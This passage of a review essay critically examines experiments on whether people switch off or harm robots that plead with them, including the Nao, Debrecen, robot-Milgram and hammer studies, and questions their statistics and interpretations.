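People liked the chatty robot better, and those who liked the robot better felt more stressed after the switch-off. Horstmann and colleagues take this to mean that participants had formed something like an affectionate bond with the robot, which made switching it off emotionally harder.

The effect was small. Participants rated statements such as "I am tense" from 1 to 4 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, and their average score was only 1.74. By making people like the robot more, the chatty manner raised stress by an estimated 0.08 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.20. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants rated both the robot and their stress after the switch-off. People who had just had an uncomfortable moment with the robot may have judged it more kindly as a result.

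Liking did not explain how long people hesitated. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that hesitation comes mainly from seeing the robot as autonomous, and that the conflict after the task-only conversation was "purely cognitive" rather than distressing. Neither conclusion follows from the analysis. Ruling out liking still leaves curiosity, surprise and several other possible explanations, and the paper contains no measure of how autonomous the robot seemed. The stress result compares everyone who met the chatty robot with everyone who met the task-only one, and half of these people heard no plea, so it is weak evidence about the 14 people who hesitated longest.

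The participants filled in questionnaires about how alive and how humanlike the robot seemed. The researchers could have used these ratings to test for the link between hesitation and animacy that had not appeared in the Kyoto follow-up to the iCat experiment, but they did not analyse them for the paper. *It was Tragic* cites the Nao experiment as showing that people attributed more human-like traits to a robot that protested. Horstmann and colleagues suggest this as an interpretation but report no test of it.

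The researchers asked all the participants to write what they had thought and felt when they could switch the robot off, but they published only the reasons of those who left it on, none of whom are in the timing data. For the 30 people who heard the plea and pushed the button anyway, the paper reports how many seconds they waited but not what they wrote about the wait.

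## The Debrecen experiment: a direct instruction against the robot's request

The people who left the Nao on in 2018 had only turned down an invitation to switch it off. In Debrecen, Őrsi and colleagues told all 106 participants before the task began that they had to switch the robot off at the end. The robot's request therefore conflicted with a human's instruction, as in the iCat experiment, but this robot was a humanoid that spoke of fear. The researchers counted 35 people, or 33 per cent, as not switching it off. The published accounts disagree about what those 35 people did, so it is unclear how far they disobeyed the instruction.

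### Three working relationships

The researchers tested students between October 2021 and October 2022, with breaks for COVID restrictions. They excluded two of the 114 participants because of their age, and apparently another six who switched the robot off before it could speak. The remaining 76 women and 30 men were 21 years old on average, and none had interacted with a humanoid robot in person before.

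Őrsi and colleagues tested whether people give more weight to a robot's request after working with it as an equal than after being in charge of it. They divided participants into three groups. The task used a board three tiles wide and seven long, illustrated with landscapes.

In the equal-partner group, the robot and the participant each had a board to cross, and a small figure stood in for the participant. Each knew only the other's route, so they took turns asking whether a step was allowed, and whoever was told "no" missed a turn. In the supervisor group, only the robot had a board to cross, and it asked the participant to allow or forbid each step. In the conversation-only group, neither moved. The participant described a path through the imaginary landscape, and the robot commented three times, the last time with "Wow, that's great!"

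The equal partners only appeared to choose their own routes. Whatever path they tried, the robot blocked them four times: once at the start, twice at the fourth row and once at the sixth. This gave everyone the same experience of being under the robot's control.

The researchers predicted that equal partners would give in to the robot more often than supervisors would, because people generally have more influence over those who depend on them. They also relied on an earlier experiment in which a robot persuaded people better as a peer than as a superior. That result supported the prediction only indirectly, because the Debrecen experiment compared a robot peer with a robot subordinate.

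### About a third in every group

Thirty-four per cent of equal partners (13 of 38) left the robot on, as did 29 per cent of supervisors (10 of 35) and 36 per cent of the conversation-only group (12 of 33). The differences were not significant (p = .777). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate across the whole sample is about 25 to 42 per cent.

The working relationship may still matter despite these figures. Equal partners gave way slightly more often than supervisors, as the researchers had predicted, and the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 26 percentage points in that direction or 15 in the other. The researchers chose their sample size to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting what statisticians call a medium-sized effect. With an overall rate of one third, that would mean true rates of roughly 50, 33 and 16 per cent in the three groups, and the experiment could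 easily have missed a smaller effect.

### Fast refusals and slow concessions

Participants took an average of 19.6 seconds to respond after the plea ended. The standard deviation was 23.4 seconds, so some must have taken far longer.

The relationship seemed to matter once the researchers separated people by what they decided:

| Relationship | Switched it off | Did not switch it off |
|---|---|---|
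| Supervisor | 8.8 seconds (25 people) | 45.2 seconds (10 people) |
| Equal partner | about 15 seconds (25 people) | about 27 seconds (13 people) |
| Conversation only | about 18 seconds (21 people) | about 24 seconds (12 people) |

The two averages for supervisors are the fastest and slowest that Őrsi reports in the summary of his doctoral thesis. The other four are estimates from the test statistics in the article, which shows the averages only in a chart. Together, the six figures reproduce the overall mean of 19.6 seconds.

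In every group, people who left the robot on took longer to respond than those who switched it off. The difference was about 36 seconds among supervisors, 12 among equal partners and 6 in the conversation-only group. In the researchers' analysis, the supervisors' difference was significantly larger than the equal partners' (p = .027) and the conversation-only group's (p = .008). Őrsi and colleagues read quick decisions as firm and slow ones as reluctant, so in their view supervisors refused the robot's request more firmly and gave in to it more reluctantly. They suggest that supervisors were the least willing to accept that the robot could control them.

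They add that the request contrasted more sharply with the robot's earlier behaviour when the robot had been a subordinate. Horstmann and colleagues explained long hesitation after a businesslike conversation in a similar way. But a surprising request should slow everybody down, and the supervisors who switched the robot off were the fastest people in the experiment.

There are reasons for caution about the supervisor effect. The researchers tested for it only after noticing the pattern in their chart, so the result doesn't confirm a prediction made beforehand. The slow average also comes from only ten people, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. Two people who waited nearly two minutes and eight who waited about 28 seconds would produce those figures, and those eight would have been no slower than the equal partners who gave way. A rough recalculation that allows for the uneven spread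 raises the two p values to about .10 and .04.

The evidence that supervisors refused faster is weaker still. They switched the robot off about six seconds sooner than equal partners did and about nine seconds sooner than the conversation-only group. Neither gap is significant under the researchers' own model (p is about .3 and .14), but Őrsi still presents the faster refusal as a separate finding.

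It is also unclear whether being in charge changed anybody's speed. The average times for everyone in each group, whatever they decided, were almost identical, at about 19 seconds for supervisors and equal partners and 20 for the conversation-only group. Perhaps supervisors who hesitated for a long time tended to end up speaking to the experimenter, while people in the other groups who hesitated equally long more often pressed the button in the end. That would produce the same table without making anyone faster or slower. Random assignment can't rule this out, because it makes the three whole groups comparable, but not the ten supervisors who gave way and the 13 equal partners who did.

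The groups also differed in how much people talked. Őrsi and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors only had to answer the robot's questions, while the conversation-only group spoke to it the whole time. Any effect of being in charge could therefore come partly from having talked less.

### What "did not turn off" means

Őrsi and colleagues describe three possible responses to the plea. A participant could switch the robot off, or tell the experimenter either that they did not want to or that they did not know what to do. The 35 people counted as not switching it off therefore include people who were undecided, and the researchers do not report how many.

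The experimenter assured undecided people that they could safely switch the robot off and that it would not be harmed. The next step in the procedure begins, "Either way, they turned the robot off". Taken literally, all 106 participants eventually switched it off, including those who had said they did not want to. The sentence might refer only to the undecided people, but the follow-up interview asked participants how it had felt to turn the robot on and off, which would be an odd question for someone who had never turned it off.

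In their discussion of the results, the researchers write that the one-third of participants who did not switch the robot off asked the experimenter for further directions instead.

In the thesis summary, Őrsi instead writes that people who left the robot on told the experimenter, while it was still running, that they had finished the task. He does not mention undecided participants or any reassurance. The Hungarian text, Őrsi (2024), in *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, contains the same description, so the discrepancy did not arise in translation.

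The two accounts describe different behaviour. Someone who announces that the task is finished while the robot is still on has chosen not to follow the instruction, while someone who asks what to do is leaving the decision to the person who gave it. An employee who has orders to shut down a machine, hears an unfamiliar alarm and calls the supervisor is not disobeying, and many employers would want the employee to call.

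The article is the more detailed account, and if it is right, "deferral" describes the 33 per cent better than "refusal". About a third of the participants stopped carrying out an instruction until they had spoken to a human again. At most 33 per cent refused, and the true rate might be much lower, but the published data don't show how much lower.

Őrsi warns that a robot's influence might lead people to ignore a human's direct command, "as shown in my research", but participants who turned to the experimenter for guidance had not ignored the experimenter. *It was Tragic* also describes the outcome as compliance with the robot's request, which fits people who said they did not want to switch it off but not those who said they did not know.

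If everyone did switch the robot off after speaking to the experimenter, one calm reply was enough to overcome the plea. But the reply both repeated the instruction and assured people that the robot would not be harmed, so some may have pressed the button because they were no longer worried about hurting it, rather than out of obedience. The researchers did not report how quickly people acted after the reply or whether anyone objected again. That information would be better evidence of people's willingness to overrule a robot than the 33 per cent figure.

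Three raters judged that 27 people expressed uncertainty in the interviews and 26 expressed fear, while ten made remarks such as "But it's just a robot." Six gave answers like "I was afraid of ruining it." Őrsi and colleagues do not break these numbers down by decision, so we can't tell from the interviews why the 35 people held back. The researchers did find that people who reported more tension after the request were more likely to leave the robot on, which would fit indecision at least as well as sympathy.

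### Missing comparisons and a hand-held stopwatch

Like the iCat experiment, this one had no silent robot for comparison. This matters less for the leave-on rate, because the robot spoke only when a participant was about to switch it off. All 106 people had therefore started to follow the instruction before they heard the plea. In the 2018 experiment, almost everyone whose robot stayed silent tried to switch it off. The robot's words probably made the 35 people stop, although, as in 2018, the experiment can't separate the effect of the appeal to pity from that of surprise.

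The lack of a comparison group in which the robot stayed silent is a bigger problem for the times, because we can't tell how many of the 19.6 seconds the plea added.

The experimenter timed responses with a stopwatch app on a phone while also operating the robot. Őrsi and colleagues acknowledge that this method was open to human error and recommend video. An error of half a second would hardly matter when the difference was 36 seconds. A bigger concern is that the experimenter knew which group each participant was in and had to judge when a response began. The experimenter would also have had trouble seeing a participant press the button from behind a partition.

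The times in the two columns also end at different events, one when the participant starts to press a button and the other when the participant speaks to the experimenter. Interrupting someone who is apparently busy behind a partition takes longer than pressing a button, because people have to work out what to say and may first wait to see whether help comes. The experimenter never prompted them, however long they hesitated. Part of the difference between the columns may therefore reflect the extra effort of speaking up. Supervisors may also have found it harder to ask for help, since they had just spent the whole task making the decisions.

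Because the robot made its plea in a foreign language, some of the hesitation may be time participants needed to understand an unexpected sentence or check that they had heard it correctly. Őrsi and colleagues recognize this extra burden but argue that it is realistic, because robots on the market speak few languages and most users would have to use a foreign one. They asked participants whether the foreign language had bothered them, but left the question out of the analysis because it did not fit with the rest of the questionnaire.

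Payment is less of a worry, because the researchers found no significant difference in decisions or times between the 73 people they paid and the 33 they did not. Most or all of the unpaid people were psychology students from the trial weeks.

### Does a third of people comply regardless of context?

Őrsi concludes that a significant proportion of people, one third in his experiment, will obey an unexpected request from a humanoid robot "regardless of context". He cites the similar rates in his three groups and in the 2018 experiment.

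The three groups had similar contexts. All the participants were students, and the room, robot, instruction, plea and experimenter were the same for everyone. Only the few minutes before the plea varied, and the experiment could have detected an effect of that variation only if it was very large.

The similarity between the 2018 and Debrecen results, 30 and 33 per cent, could be a coincidence, because the procedures differed and the percentages count different things. The 2018 figure counts the 13 people who left the robot on after its plea. They never tried to switch it off while the experimenter was away, and they had nobody in the room to ask. The Debrecen figure counts participants who spoke to an experimenter a few steps away, on the other side of a partition. Having the experimenter so close made it easy to ask for help, which may have raised the count, but it may also have discouraged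 open disobedience.

The iCat experiment contradicts the claim more directly, at least for robots in general. Participants there were also told to switch off a robot that pleaded with them, and all 38 switched it off. If the true rates in Eindhoven and Debrecen were the same, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. Őrsi could reply that his claim covers only humanoid robots, which the iCat is not, but then the kind of robot is part of the context that matters.

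The gap may also come from different ways of counting. Someone in Eindhoven who hesitated, voiced doubts and then turned the dial counted as switching the robot off. If everybody in Debrecen eventually pressed the button, the same rule would give a leave-on rate of zero there too. In both experiments, people instructed to switch off a robot would then have done it eventually, although the plea delayed them. This also affects the comparison between Eindhoven and the 2018 experiment, where the most obvious explanation for the different rates was that one group had an instruction and the other an invitation. The third of participants in Debrecen who held back despite an instruction are evidence against that explanation only if some of them still refused after a word from the experimenter.

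Őrsi makes a similar comparison of hesitation times. He argues that the plea distracted his participants more than it did those in 2018, because his slowest group averaged 45.2 seconds and the slowest group in the earlier experiment averaged 14.4. But his figure comes from people who did not switch the robot off, and Horstmann and colleagues excluded all such people from their times. The difference is much smaller among people who heard a plea and then switched the robot off, who averaged about 14 seconds in Debrecen and 10 in the 2018 experiment.

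A later experiment, *The Effect of Interdependence and Co-presence on Compliance with a Rule-breaking Robot* (Geitung, 2025), varied both the working relationship and the kind of request. Participants sorted boxes by colour in a virtual-reality warehouse while a virtual robot either brought them the boxes or did unrelated work beside them. When a box of ambiguous colour appeared, the robot asked the participant to break the rules of the task. The working relationship did not significantly affect how many people complied or how long they hesitated.

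This does not refute the supervisor effect, because nobody in the warehouse was in charge of the robot and nobody had to switch it off. Geitung also lists a short task, ambiguous instructions and a possible ceiling effect among the experiment's weaknesses. So many people may have complied in both groups that there was little room for a difference. If compliance was that high, the proportion of people who side with a robot against a human's rule depends heavily on what the robot asks for, so the figure of one third does not apply generally.

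## Which people give way: attitudes to robots and beliefs about minds

Every participant in Debrecen heard the same plea from the same robot, but a third left it on and the rest switched it off. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by people's attitudes to robots, their enthusiasm for technology, their feelings during the experiment and their beliefs about minds. They have found several associations, but none reliably predicts who will leave a robot on.

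### Who hesitated in 2018

Horstmann and colleagues measured unease with robots using a negative attitudes scale. Participants rated 14 statements, such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot", from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies completely). The average score was 2.63. A second questionnaire measured technical affinity, meaning enthusiasm for technology and trust in it, and the average score was 3.48.

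Horstmann and colleagues expected the plea to have more effect on people who felt positive about robots and technology. They tested this with a regression model that lets the effect of the plea on hesitation time vary with a person's score. They then used the model to estimate the plea's effect at scores one standard deviation below and above the average. These estimates are called "simple slopes". The p values in the table are the ones they reported, and the effects in seconds are calculated from their regression coefficients.

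| | Score | Extra hesitation after a plea | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few negative attitudes | 2.0 | 9.2 seconds | .001 |
| More negative attitudes | 3.3 | 1.2 seconds | .647 |
| High technical affinity | 4.0 | 8.6 seconds | .002 |
| Low technical affinity | 2.9 | 2.1 seconds | .386 |

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the plea did not delay people with "highly negative attitudes", but they apply that label to a score of 3.3, which is barely above the midpoint of the scale. The people with "low" technical affinity were near the midpoint too. Most participants were taking technical degrees, so few of them can have strongly disliked technology. The experiment compares people who felt positive about robots with people who felt roughly neutral, so it can't show how someone with a real aversion to robots would respond.

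The evidence for technical affinity is also weaker than it looks in the table. Showing that two effects differ requires a test of the difference itself, and it isn't enough that one effect is significant and the other is not. That test gave a p value of .034 for negative attitudes but .077 for technical affinity. The researchers count the second result as support for their prediction, although it is above their threshold of .05.

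A few very slow people may have produced both results. Nearly all of the extra hesitation came from the 14 people who heard the task-only robot plead and then switched it off. If the slowest of them happened to be relaxed about robots and keen on technology, the model would show the pattern in the table. The researchers found a similar pattern for the robot's style: the task-only robot added about 11 seconds among people with few negative attitudes to robots. The same slow people would produce that pattern too, so it doesn't independently confirm the others.

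It is also unclear whether the scores describe what people thought before they met the robot, because the paper does not say when participants filled in this questionnaire. Participants who met the task-only robot had more negative attitudes than those who met the chatty one, with averages of about 2.8 and 2.5. Random assignment would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. If participants filled in the questionnaire after the meeting, a dull conversation with the task-only robot may have lowered their opinion of robots.

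Even if the pattern is real, it concerns only who hesitated before switching the robot off, because the hesitation times exclude everyone who left it on. Horstmann and colleagues do not report whether attitudes predicted the decision to switch it off or leave it on. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that the 16 people missing from the times, 14 of whom left the robot on, scored about 2.5 for negative attitudes, compared with 2.65 for everyone else. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Őrsi and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2018 experiment as confirming that people with negative attitudes are less inclined to do what a robot asks.

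### Attitudes and the decision in Debrecen

Őrsi and colleagues tested whether people's attitudes to robots predicted their decision to switch one off. Before the task, participants rated 49 statements about robots from −3 to +3. The statements covered 12 aspects of attitude, including familiarity, usefulness and negative attitudes ("I feel scared around robots"). The researchers predicted that people with more negative attitudes would be less likely to leave the robot on.

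A direct comparison did not support this, as negative attitudes did not differ significantly between people who switched the robot off and people who didn't (p = .388). If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the more negative group would have the higher score about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

The researchers then built a regression model to predict the decision from gender, age, the working relationship, several kinds of attitude and people's later ratings of the experience. This model had 21 terms and did not predict the decision significantly better than chance (p = .378). They then tried smaller versions to find the best fit and settled on one with three predictors: negative attitudes, comfort with the robot and tension caused by its request.

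In the smaller model, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching the robot off by 1.67 (p = .033). For someone with an average chance of switching it off, this raises the chance from 67 to about 77 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 to 2.67, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite large.

A result that appears only after this kind of search is weaker evidence than its p value suggests, because the p value is valid only if the researchers chose the model before they saw the data. If none of the 21 terms were related to the decision, about one would still fall below .05 by chance, and a search for the best fit would tend to keep it. The smaller model's chi-square statistic, which measures how much the predictors improve its fit, was 13.7. That would be impressive for three predictors chosen in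 advance (p = .003), but the best three of 21 unrelated predictors would typically reach about 11. A fair test would try the same three predictors on new participants.

The result has a reasonable defence. People who dislike robots probably felt less comfortable with this one, and in Debrecen people who felt less comfortable were more likely to leave the robot on. If dislike made people more likely to switch it off and discomfort made them less likely to, the two effects would partly cancel out in a direct comparison. Comparing people who were equally comfortable would then reveal the effect of dislike.

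However, participants rated their comfort after the decision, and adjusting for something measured afterwards can create a spurious association. Suppose that disliking robots doesn't influence the decision, but that both disliking robots and not following an instruction make people uncomfortable. Among people who report the same high discomfort, those who switched the robot off would then dislike robots more on average, because their discomfort couldn't have come from failing to follow the instruction. The model would show a link between negative attitudes and switching off, as it did in Debrecen, even though attitudes had no effect on the decision.

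The abstract overstates the finding when it says that "positive robot attitudes" increased the likelihood of leaving the robot on. The smaller, final model includes only negative attitudes, and people who aren't scared of robots don't necessarily like them. The researchers also measured more positive feelings, including interest in robots and agreement with statements such as "I think the NAO robot is very friendly", but none of these measures is in the final model. Őrsi and colleagues chose the long questionnaire because they thought attitudes involve more than like and dislike, which is a good reason not to treat a low score on negative attitudes as a high score on positive ones.

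### Tension and discomfort

The odds of leaving the robot on rose by about 45 per cent with each extra point of tension (p = .014) and by 43 per cent with each one-point drop in comfort (p = .032). Őrsi and colleagues suggest that tense participants may have been too shocked to act, or may have obeyed because the robot seemed afraid. They acknowledge that their experiment can't show which.

The wording of the questions suggests a simpler explanation for tension. Two of the four statements were about indecision. One was "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off", and the other was about having a hard time deciding whether to listen to the robot or the experimenter. These two were also the most closely tied to the overall tension factor. The 35 people counted as not switching the robot off include some who told the experimenter they did not know what to do, so it is not surprising that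 these people later agreed they had been unsure.

The comfort ratings are less circular, since they came from statements such as "Working with NAO was frightening". They suggest that some people may hold back because a robot unsettles them. In 2018, by contrast, most of those who left the robot on wrote that they pitied it or respected its wishes. Őrsi and colleagues propose that employers could reduce this discomfort by teaching staff how robots work. But since participants gave these ratings afterwards, holding back may have caused the discomfort.

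### Beliefs about minds

Whether people switch off a robot might depend more on what they think a mind is than on whether they like robots. In *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?*, Spatola (2019) describes an experiment in which a human asked participants to turn a robot off, and the robot protested. Spatola compared dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the body, with people who hold a computational view, in which the mind results from processes that a machine could in principle carry out. Dualists were more likely to have negative attitudes to robots and to switch the robot off. This account of the study relies on a summary by Őrsi and colleagues.

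The result makes sense if dualists assume that a machine lacks whatever a mind requires and so cannot be afraid. But Őrsi and colleagues note that Spatola reported relationships between variables without saying how many people made each choice, so there is no leave-on rate to compare with the other experiments. Their summary is also inconsistent, first describing dualists as separating mind from body and then defining dualism as the view that the mind is inherently connected with the body. Spatola also merged different religious positions into the two categories.

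Since dualists also tended to have more negative attitudes to robots, either the belief or the dislike could explain why they switched the robot off. Researchers could separate the two by randomly varying what people believe. Study 4 of *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used a suitable method. Participants received an expert's arguments that robots either can or cannot have a conscious mind, then said how comfortable they would be in a shop or restaurant with humanoid robot staff. Giving people the same arguments before they decide whether to switch off a robot would test whether the belief affects the decision.

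Neither belief settles what a person should think of a particular robot, however. Someone with a computational view can believe that a future machine might have a mind and still be certain that a Nao doesn't, and someone who believes in spirits may think machines have them too. In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska examined animism, the belief that spirits exist in all material things. In two studies with participants from various cultures, they found that animism influenced people's general tendency to see robots as having minds or spirits, which influenced how much thought, emotion and intention people attributed to robots. A link between dualism and switching a robot off might therefore be weaker or reversed where animist beliefs are common.

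People can also reject the computational view without being dualists. In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) reject it on the basis of a theory they call biological idealism, and argue that unplugging an AI that begs for its existence is the rational choice. A questionnaire that sorts people into dualists and computationalists has no category for this view.

Thellman (2026) points out similar problems with asking people whether a robot has a mind. A yes-or-no question leaves no room for people who are undecided, and it often doesn't specify whether it is about today's robots or robots in principle. People may also treat a robot as if it had a mind in one situation without believing that it has one. A participant could treat a Nao this way for ten minutes and leave it on, while sincerely denying that it has a mind.

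People's feelings can also differ from their beliefs. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), people watched someone tear the legs off a spider-shaped robot. One participant judged this morally acceptable but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain."

There is stronger evidence that disliking robots affects how people respond to machines that seem to have minds. Grundke (2024) describes two online experiments, with 391 and 617 participants, in which people read about a robot that either had or lacked complex, human-like capabilities. The more negative people's attitudes to robots were, the more averse they were to the robot with a mind compared with the one without. This could help explain why a plea has less effect on people who dislike robots, as they may find a robot more unpleasant when it seems to have a will of its own. But the participants only read descriptions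 and did not have to switch off a robot.

### Predicting who will give way

Nobody can yet predict who will leave a robot on. The Debrecen ratings of tension and comfort can't be used for prediction because they weren't available before the decision. Of the attitudes measured beforehand, only negative attitudes remain in the final model, and they showed no significant difference in the direct comparison. Guessing that every participant in Debrecen would switch the robot off would have been right 67 per cent of the time.

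The main obstacle to learning which people give way is that so few have left a robot on. In the 2018 experiment, 13 people did so after a plea, and in Debrecen at most 35 did. A common rule of thumb for this kind of regression is to have about ten people with the rarer outcome for each term in the model. By that standard, the Debrecen data could support three or four terms, but the model had 21. Őrsi and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions needed more participants.

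Nearly all the participants in the 2018 and Debrecen experiments were also students who had volunteered to meet a robot. People who strongly dislike robots are unlikely to sign up, so the participants probably had fairly similar attitudes, which makes any effect of attitude hard to detect. Attitudes might predict the decision much better in a hospital or warehouse, where people who dislike robots may have to work with them.

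A larger study could settle part of this. Suppose 40 per cent of people with relatively favourable attitudes to robots would leave a robot on after it pleaded to stay on, compared with 25 per cent of people with relatively unfavourable attitudes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 150 people in each group, nearly three times as many as took part in Debrecen.

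## When the experimenter insists: electric shocks and hammers

Since attitudes and beliefs predict so little, the situation may matter more than the person. One part of the situation, pressure from the experimenter, was barely tested in the switch-off experiments. In two other experiments, at Eindhoven University of Technology, an experimenter urged reluctant participants to keep hurting a robot or to destroy it. No participant is recorded as refusing in either experiment.

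### Milgram's 40 per cent

In Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, participants tested a man's memory for pairs of words and punished his mistakes with what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The man, known as the learner, was an actor who received no shocks but protested more and more. When participants hesitated, the experimenter could urge them on with four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on," according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an online teaching resource.

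Milgram ran many versions of this experiment, with very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the counts. In the best-known version, the learner cried out from the next room, and 25 of 40 participants (62.5 per cent) went to 450 volts. Other accounts, including FORRT's, give 65 per cent, which matches several close variants where 26 of 40 did. The figure of 40 per cent comes from the "Proximity" version, in which the learner sat in the participant's room and 16 of 40 went to 450 volts.

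Bartneck's team at Eindhoven copied the "Proximity" version, so their result should be compared with that version's 40 per cent. A reader who knows only Milgram's more famous result could think the gap between humans and robots was smaller, or suspect the team of picking a convenient number.

### The robot learner

In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) replaced the learner with a robot on the table in front of the participant. Its face could show emotion, and its arms shook harder as the voltage rose. It said things such as "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." The experimenter told the 20 participants, all students or employees of the university, that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. They had to teach it word combinations and raise the shock by 15 volts after each mistake. The experimenter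 stayed in the room and, if they wanted to stop, urged them up to three times to continue.

All 20 participants went to 450 volts. The true refusal rate could still be as high as 17 per cent because the sample was so small, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference from Milgram's experiment, in which 16 of 40 people went that far. In his best-known version, 25 of 40 did, and even that gap would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. Bartneck and Hu, who reported the experiment again in 2008, conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people. They suggest that the media equation may not extend to abuse.

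The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because nobody in Eindhoven shocked a human learner and Milgram's participants were members of the American public four decades earlier. People who volunteer for experiments today can be very obedient even when the victim is human. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers (3.3 per cent) disobeyed orders in a series of coercion experiments in which people sent real shocks to another person. If the Eindhoven participants had been that obedient, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance of all 20 going to the end with a human learner too. Caspar's volunteers had less reason to refuse than Milgram's, though, because their shocks were real and so can't have come anywhere near 450 volts.

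Participants also had a reason to discount what the robot said. The experimenter had told them at the start that they must give the shocks even if the robot refused to continue, so when it did refuse, they could take this as part of the procedure. In the switch-off experiments, the robot's pleas came without warning.

Bartneck and Hu write that participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. They don't report how many people tried to stop or how much urging each one needed, so the result doesn't show how much the urging mattered. If 15 of the 20 tried to stop and then carried on, the urging had a large effect, but if only one did, nearly everyone would have reached 450 volts without it.

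### A gentler experimenter

A virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment gives some idea of what happens when the experimenter pushes less. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues had 23 people give shocks to a life-sized virtual woman who protested and demanded to stop. The participants all knew she wasn't real and that they could leave at any time. When they asked the experimenter for advice, he said it was best for the experiment to continue but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

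Six of the 23 participants stopped before the last shock. Another six said afterwards that they had wanted to stop but carried on. Everyone who had wanted to stop said it was because of negative feelings about what was happening. Eleven people saw the woman only briefly and then received her answers as text, without protests, and none of them stopped. Microsoft's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?* reports that 85 per cent completed the task in a later version with a virtual man animated from an actor's movements, although they showed signs of stress.

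Six of 23 people refused with the virtual woman, compared with none of 20 with the robot. Chance would produce a difference like this only about one time in 50. The result fits the idea that people act on their discomfort more often when an experimenter lets them. But the virtual woman also looked human, which might have made people more reluctant whatever the experimenter said.

### The hammer

Everyone in Bartneck and Hu's first experiment had reached the maximum voltage, so the researchers worried that they could not tell from it how far people would go. In their second experiment, they asked 25 industrial design students to "kill" a Microbug, a cheap crawling toy robot with two light sensors that steers towards a torch. In the clever version, both sensors were highly sensitive. In the stupid version, one was set to minimum sensitivity, so the robot kept veering to one side.

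The experimenter told participants that the study was testing genetic algorithms for developing intelligent robots. After they guided the robot with a torch for three minutes, a computer always announced that the robot was not intelligent enough. The experimenter then gave them a hammer and said that the robot had to die at once or it might pass on its genes to the next generation. If participants hesitated, the experimenter told them that killing it was "absolutely necessary" for the study, and gave up only after three refusals in a row.

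Bartneck and Hu don't state how many people complied, but apparently everyone used the hammer, since they mention no refusals and classified the damage to all 25 robots. Two robots had only scratches or broken antennas, and six were almost completely destroyed.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* notes that some researchers think Milgram's participants obeyed because people tend to continue what they have started, and each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before. A hammer blow doesn't start mildly, so gradual increases can't be the only reason people follow orders to harm robots.

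Stupid robots received about three times as many blows as clever ones (p = .045), but the number of pieces and the level of damage did not differ significantly. We can't infer much reluctance from this, because someone who pities a robot might tap it gently several times or destroy it with one heavy stroke. Bartneck and Hu saw both on the videos. Skill also mattered, since the women seemed to find the hammer harder to handle than the men did.

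How long people hesitated before the first blow and how often the experimenter prodded them would have been more informative. The researchers had planned to measure the hesitation, but a camera fault left two thirds of the recordings without sound, so they could measure neither. As with the shocks, nobody knows how many people obeyed only because the experimenter insisted.

In the few usable videos, almost everyone giggled or laughed towards the end. Bartneck and Hu compare this with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants, one of whom said he had been trying to stifle his laughter in "a totally impossible situation". Several students also objected, saying things like "The robot is innocent" and "This is inhumane!" The laughter may well have come from discomfort, but the order to kill a toy before it could pass on its genes was also funny, and some of the remarks may have been jokes.

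The Microbug couldn't speak, so these students never had to ignore a plea. Any reluctance they felt came from the act itself or from the three minutes they had spent playing with the robot.

### Distress without an order

Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a test by Marieke Wieringa, a psychologist at the Dutch university, in which participants could either do a boring task or shake a robot. The longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most people had no trouble shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. In related tests, people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed distressed and were less willing to shake it again.

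The university gives no sample sizes or percentages, so "most people" could mean anything from a narrow majority to nearly everyone. Still, Wieringa's participants gave up some of their own time to spare a robot that whimpered, while everyone in the shock experiment overrode a robot that begged in words. Wieringa's participants could spare the robot without disobeying anyone, but that may not fully explain the difference, because shaking a robot for your own convenience is also harder to justify than shocking one for science.

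Harming a robot may change how people see it. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ran two online experiments in which 429 and 677 people read about a robot called George. In some versions a Dr Richardson deliberately damaged George, for example by stabbing its sensors with a scalpel, while in others he looked after it. Readers thought the robot more capable of feeling pain when Richardson had harmed it. The researchers found no evidence that this effect depended on whether George could detect and simulate emotions.

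If the same happens to people who do the harm themselves, giving the shocks may have caused some of the compassion in the shock experiment. That compassion would then be weak evidence of how participants had felt towards the robot beforehand. However, the online participants were only judging someone else's behaviour, and people who have just hurt a robot may prefer to believe that it can't feel pain.

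Readers also thought Dr Richardson was less kind and helpful if he had harmed the robot. A participant might therefore spare a robot to avoid looking cruel, even without feeling sorry for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested that people condemn cruelty to robots more readily than they praise kindness to them, but *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) did not confirm this.

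### Authority and sympathy

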